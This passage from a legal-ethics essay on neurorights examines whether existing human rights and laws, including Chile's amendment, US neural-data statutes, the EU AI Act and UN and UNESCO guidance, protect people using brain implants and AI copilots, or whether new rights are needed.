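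Neither the right to mental integrity nor the right to psychological continuity fits Leggett's case easily. The implant recorded brain activity and gave warnings, so removing it did not directly manipulate any neural signal. However, *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* argues that mental integrity might protect the device itself, based on the "extended mind" thesis that objects outside the brain can be part of mental states. This argument would help Leggett, but it bases a legal claim on a disputed theory of mind. Psychological continuity is closer to what she lost, but that right was meant to protect neural functioning, and it does not specify which self to preserve when both the implant and its removal changed her.

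In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on consent. Trial participants may agree before surgery that doctors will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin accept that this agreement can be valid, but they doubt that it should settle the matter years later, once someone depends on the implant and experiences it as part of herself. Nobody can know beforehand what losing it will be like. They propose that researchers ask for consent again at intervals, and that participants who leave a study should not automatically have to give up the implant. More people may soon face the problem, because in March 2026 China approved for routine clinical use an implant that helps paralysed people move their hands, an approval that Zhao and Lin describe as a world first.

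Their proposal does not ensure support for an implant if the company behind it closes. The device may need repairs and technical help, so permission to keep it is of limited use unless someone has set aside money for maintenance. Doctors may also have medical reasons to remove it, such as an infection. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* cautions that people who speak of "forced explantation" can overlook doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm.

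### When the user has agreed to the copilot

Suppose a woman agrees to use an AI copilot, the copilot works as described, and after a few months she feels that her movements are no longer her own. This does not violate her mental integrity, because she consented and the software corrects a cursor without manipulating her neural signals. Her consent also rules out a violation of psychological continuity.

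Yet in the December article, Ienca offers psychological continuity as a guide for this kind of AI assistance, and writes that users should keep a right to control their behaviour without "feelings of loss of control". This right is much broader than the one he and Andorno defined in April, which leaves out users who consent. Taken literally, it would count against the epilepsy implant because of how Patient 3 felt, and it could count against the UCLA copilot, however much that helped the paralysed participant. It would also protect users from a feeling that no engineer can guarantee to prevent.

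One possible reply, which Tesink and colleagues explore for implants that adjust their own stimulation, is that the AI itself is the third party. They imagine a patient who agrees to an implant that treats depression by stimulating one brain system. After months of learning, the algorithm starts to stimulate another, which makes her euphoric and impulsive. They compare this to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and performs a second operation while the patient is unconscious. If the device is a moral agent in a minimal sense, it may have infringed her rights. But if it has become part of her own agency, no separate agent remains to infringe them, and the right would not protect her just when the machine is most involved in her mental life. It seems safer for the law to hold the manufacturer and the doctor to the limits of her consent than to decide whether an algorithm is a moral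 agent.

The surgeon comparison is useful even without the claim about machine agency. A woman who consents to a copilot at $\alpha = 0.3$ has not consented to whatever a later software update does. If the company raises $\alpha$ to 0.8 without telling her, it takes away control she did not agree to give up. Ienca could reasonably extend the right to psychological continuity to cover this. Gilbert and colleagues recommend preparing patients before surgery for possible changes in how they see themselves, which would also make the first consent better informed. But none of this helps her if she understood the risk, received exactly the assistance she agreed to, and still feels estranged. She can withdraw consent, but if she is severely paralysed, that may mean losing the ability to act at all.

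Her problem looks more like one for design standards. She needs to be able to lower $\alpha$ without switching the copilot off, see when the software is steering, and override it. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* suggests that a right could still support such standards. The paper extends mental privacy to cases where a poor decoder reveals speech the user meant to keep private, even though no outsider has intruded. Extending psychological continuity in a similar way could require makers to give users real control over AI assistance. The right would have to specify what the device must let users do, not only how they should feel, because the experiments by van Acken and Evans suggest that a company could preserve users' sense of agency by hiding how much the software does.

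## Whether these protections need new human rights

### Cognitive liberty and freedom of thought

A regulator could require makers of brain-machine interfaces to let users override an AI copilot, and this would not require a new human right. Ienca goes further in his fourth and fifth premises, arguing that existing rights may not be specific enough and that the law should therefore recognise four more. The case for a new right to cognitive liberty faces the most direct challenge, because international law already protects freedom of thought without exception.

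In Ienca's December article, cognitive liberty covers both using neurotechnology and refusing it, including in "implicitly coercive" applications. For example, a warehouse might call its attention-monitoring headsets voluntary but give the best shifts to workers who wear them. In their April paper, Ienca and Andorno defended only the freedom to refuse, so their analysis does not fully support the broader right in the December article.

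Ienca and Andorno claim that cognitive liberty "cannot be reduced to existing rights" because every other liberty depends on it. Someone who has lost control of their own mind cannot freely speak, worship or vote. This dependence shows that cognitive liberty is important, but not that it is a new right. In 1937, US Supreme Court Justice Benjamin Cardozo described freedom of thought in almost the same terms, as a condition of nearly every other freedom. Sententia, one of the first advocates of cognitive liberty, presented it as an update of freedom of thought.

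In 2021, Ienca set out the argument for relying on freedom of thought, which is already in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty. Under the principle of parsimony, or Occam's razor, lawyers should not add a right when an existing one will do. For this to work, he argued, freedom of thought would have to cover a person's whole inner life, including emotions and unconscious processes, and not only the expression of beliefs.

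This works well for the freedom to refuse. A government that forced a dissident to wear a stimulator that dampened anger would clearly be interfering with thought. But an absolute right this broad would also forbid doctors from treating people with psychosis against their will, since treatment changes their thoughts and emotions. Many countries allow this for some patients, and courts would probably narrow the meaning of "thought" before they ruled all such treatment illegal. The freedom to use neurotechnology fits less well, since few people would want an unconditional right to buy a brain stimulator. It fits better under the right to private life, which allows limits. Existing law could therefore cover both parts of cognitive liberty, but probably not under a single right.

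### Testing a proposed right

Ienca and Andorno accept that rights inflation is a danger, since human rights in general lose force if people call every desirable thing a human right. To guard against this, they adopt four criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston and four conditions from the philosopher James Nickel. The table applies them to mental privacy.

| Test | Result for mental privacy |
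|---|---|
| **Alston:** reflects a fundamentally important social value | Passes |
| **Alston:** fits existing human rights law without merely repeating it | Doubtful, because privacy is already a human right |
| **Alston:** can attract a very high degree of international consensus | Plausible for the principle, less so for its exceptions |
| **Alston:** precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties | Passes for consent to data collection, unclear for court-ordered scans |
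| **Nickel:** concerns a very important good | Passes |
| **Nickel:** answers a common and serious threat | Serious, but not yet common |
| **Nickel:** imposes justifiable burdens, no larger than necessary | Depends on the exceptions for research and criminal evidence |
| **Nickel:** feasible in most countries | Probably, though enforcement against foreign companies would be hard |

Ienca and Andorno say that all four of their rights pass the tests, but they do not apply the tests one by one to any of them. The main problem for mental privacy is repetition, since they concede that existing privacy and data protection rules could in principle cover brain data. They argue that more protection is needed because of the inception problem and because people have limited control over their brain signals.

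A right can still be useful if it derives from an older one. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, even though a court could have treated data protection as part of private life. A right to mental privacy would be useful in the same way if it settled a question that ordinary privacy leaves open, such as whether a court may order a scan of a suspect's brain. Ienca and Andorno also leave that question open, so their right is hardest to distinguish from ordinary privacy where a difference would matter most.

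Nickel's requirement that the threat be common raises another difficulty, because the decoders that come closest to reading private thought need surgery or a large scanner, as well as a cooperative subject. Ienca's later version of the right also covers mental states inferred from other data. That threat is much more common, so this version passes Nickel's test more easily. But it is also closer to an ordinary right to privacy, which makes Alston's test harder to pass.

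### The precedent of genetics

Ienca and Andorno point out that human rights law has adapted to new science before. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and another on human genetic data in 2003. Both recognise a right not to know one's own genetic information, which protects people who don't want to learn, for example, whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease. They also adapt older rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, to genetics.

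The genetic declarations are a good answer to anyone who thinks it is too early to legislate, because the first came six years before scientists announced that they had finished the Human Genome Project. They are a weaker argument for four new rights. The right not to know was new because it lets people avoid information about themselves, while privacy normally keeps information from others. Mental privacy looks more like genetic privacy, an old right that the declarations extended. Patient 3 in the epilepsy trial, whose implant constantly reminded her of her illness, might have had more use for a right not to know, but genetics already provides a model for that right. Neither declaration is a binding treaty, so the precedent supports shared principles more than enforceable rights.

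### How Ienca's position changed

Ienca has become more cautious about calling these rights new. In April 2017, he and Andorno presented "four new rights" that met the tests, but traced each one to an older right. They described mental integrity as a "reconceptualization" of a right in the EU Charter, and psychological continuity as a special case of the right to identity, which the European Court of Human Rights had derived from the right to private life. By December, Ienca had left open whether the four rights were new.

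Ienca's emphasis has changed more than his basic view. In 2021, he wrote that the most parsimonious approach would be to treat neurorights as evolutionary interpretations by default, and to use tests like Alston's and Nickel's to decide whether any of them was a new human right. This puts the burden of proof on people who want new rights. Yet the same paper concludes that neurorights are "not merely repetitive" of existing frameworks, which is one of Alston's criteria, again without testing them individually.

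*Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) describes three positions: the law needs new rights, new interpretations of existing rights, or neither. Its 19 authors, who include Andorno and several critics of new rights, take no side. They agree that established rights already apply to many uses of neurotechnology, and that protection could come from treaties, constitutions, ordinary statutes or a combination. Ienca's 2021 paper likewise places neurorights alongside data protection, consumer, health and criminal law. That seems right, because a headset company needs to know how long it may keep a recording, and human rights rarely specify such limits.

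### Bublitz's case against new rights

The most detailed attack came from Bublitz, a legal scholar whose work Ienca and Andorno had used to define cognitive liberty. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), he argues that campaigners should stop lobbying for these rights. His target is the list promoted by the Neurorights Initiative, Rafael Yuste's group at Columbia University: personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias.

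Bublitz first warns of rights inflation. Human rights are few and powerful, and each one limits what a democratic majority can decide. A strict right to mental privacy might block useful medical research or keep legitimate evidence out of court. Anyone who proposes a new right should therefore first show where current law fails. The Initiative argued that the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights could not have foreseen neurotechnology. He replies that drafters make rights abstract so that they can apply to things nobody foresaw, and that courts and UN bodies keep developing them.

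He also accuses the Initiative of neuroexceptionalism, or treating the brain as a special case without good reason. He asks why neural data should need a separate legal framework when phone locations, search histories and bank records can be just as revealing. A related mistake, neuroessentialism, is to assume that the real explanation of a person's mind and behaviour always lies in the brain. This assumption encourages lawmakers to equate protecting a person with protecting neurons, even when the harm is social or psychological and has little to do with a device.

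Bublitz then applies Alston's criteria to each right and finds that none passes. Judges applying a right to free will would have to settle a question that philosophers have debated for centuries. "Personal identity" could mean being the same person over time, or having a certain character. Mental privacy is clear enough, but he considers it redundant because the general right to privacy already implies it. If European data protection law does not cover some neural data, legislators could add "neurodata" to its list of sensitive categories.

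The complaint that the Initiative skipped the legal scholarship mostly does not apply to Ienca, since he and Andorno examined the treaties and defined their terms. The objections to the Initiative's proposed rights on free will, augmentation and algorithmic bias do not apply either, because Ienca and Andorno do not include those rights in their list. Their right to psychological continuity is more precise than the Initiative's right to identity because it at least specifies alteration by others without consent.

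The objection that mental privacy is redundant applies fully, and so does much of the charge of neuroexceptionalism. Ienca and Andorno claimed a difference of degree, which is a modest form of exceptionalism, and Ienca conceded much of the point with his broader definition in 2021. Neuroessentialism is a problem for their argument that cognitive liberty deserves its own right because the brain underlies every other freedom. Blood circulation also underlies every other freedom, but the law does not recognize a separate right to it.

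Defenders of new rights have some good replies. One is that courts can be slow to act, because they have to wait for someone to bring a case, and a person whose brain recordings were secretly copied may never find out. But treaties are slow too, and an ordinary statute can usually close a gap sooner. Another reply came three months after Bublitz's paper, when Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) published the kind of legal review he had found missing, *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*. The best reply uses Bublitz's concession that separating a right from the broader right it comes from can sometimes help, for doctrinal or symbolic reasons. A named right to mental privacy could make judges and legislators notice a problem they would otherwise treat as one more dispute about data.

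On balance, Bublitz has the better argument about new human rights, but he does not claim that current law is adequate. He accepts that neurotechnology can interfere with human rights and that legal protection against manipulation may have gaps. Even the campaigners have moved towards his position. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the Neurorights Foundation has removed from its website a mission statement calling for new human rights. In *Advocacy*, on its page about the United Nations, the foundation now writes of the need to "clarify and further interpret international law".

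### What binding law already does

An Indian case shows that an existing right can protect people from forced brain testing without a new neuroright. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes a test that Indian police have used since the 2000s. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software checks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a related brain-wave test violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. Police may still test people who consent before a magistrate, but a suspect under police pressure may not consent freely.

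In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution through Law 21.383, which added a passage to the existing guarantee of life and of physical and psychological integrity. The passage requires legislation on the use of technology in people to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. The amendment is binding, but it extends an existing right rather than creating a separate one. Ienca wrote that the reform defined mental integrity as a fundamental right, but the constitution had protected psychological integrity since 1980.

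Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, soon tested it in court. He had bought an EEG headset from the US company Emotiv, which stored his recordings in its cloud and would not let him export them without a paid licence. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling is binding in his case and shows that a constitutional protection for brain data can have practical effects. It is weaker evidence that Chile needed the amendment, because the court also relied on the ordinary right to privacy and on an older law requiring consent for research.

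Several US states have regulated neural data without creating a human right. Colorado and California added it to the sensitive data covered by their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025. These laws bind companies, but their definitions leave gaps. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so a headset maker that infers mood for another purpose may fall outside it. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so it would not cover a diagnosis of depression based on someone's social media posts. Protection depends heavily on where the user lives, but UN News (2025) overstates the problem when it reports that makers of consumer devices can sell such data "without restriction".

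In Europe, the AI Act offers another way to protect people without creating new rights. It is binding and regulates AI systems whether or not they use brain data. It bans systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques when this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one means of doing so. It also bans AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which could help users who need to override a copilot.

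The AI Act partly overlaps with the rights to mental privacy and mental integrity, and is more detailed than either. But its ban on manipulation does not cover secretly changing someone's preferences without causing significant harm, which the right to psychological continuity was meant to cover. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military or national security purposes. Ienca's December article identifies that setting as one where psychological continuity might be particularly important. The Act would also not apply to a crude brain stimulator that uses no AI.

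### What international bodies recommend

International bodies have mostly chosen to interpret existing rights. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology on 5 November 2025, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025). The non-binding recommendation sets ethical standards, including for neural data, within existing human rights law. In a 2025 resolution, the UN Human Rights Council refers to "updating or clarifying" how existing human rights frameworks apply. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the UN's expert on privacy, Ana Brian Nougrères, wants a model law on neurotechnology and neural data but bases it on the existing right to privacy. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded research project, advised the EU to define neurorights within its current fundamental rights.

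This agreement counts against premise 5, but less than the number of documents might suggest, because international bodies share experts and borrow each other's language, and governments usually find it easier to reaffirm a right than to accept a new one. The documents are stronger evidence for premise 4, since rights that were already specific enough would need little clarification.

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks a focus on individual data is too narrow. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, published on 8 September 2026, the group focuses on the whole system of devices, cloud services, AI models and business practices that collects and reuses neural data. The group warns that such systems could infer mental states, adapt to the user and influence them in a continuous loop. For example, a company might train a model on thousands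 of people's recordings, each collected with consent, and then use it to influence someone who never consented. The statement is not binding and creates no right. The group's concern is close to Ienca's point about AI, but the group seeks to address it through coordinated regulation across several areas of law.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report A/81/351, dated 27 August 2026, has a narrower subject, neurotechnology in the justice system. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) notes his warning that recordings from gaming or wellness headsets could end up as evidence in court. He sees familiar rights at risk, including privacy, freedom of thought and a fair trial. According to Inside BCI, he asks states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection and to ban any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the administration of justice,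 including the use of decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories.

His recommendations do not bind governments. But if states followed them, existing rights would protect a suspect's thoughts more strongly than the original version of the right to mental privacy, because Ienca and Andorno were open to court-ordered scans.
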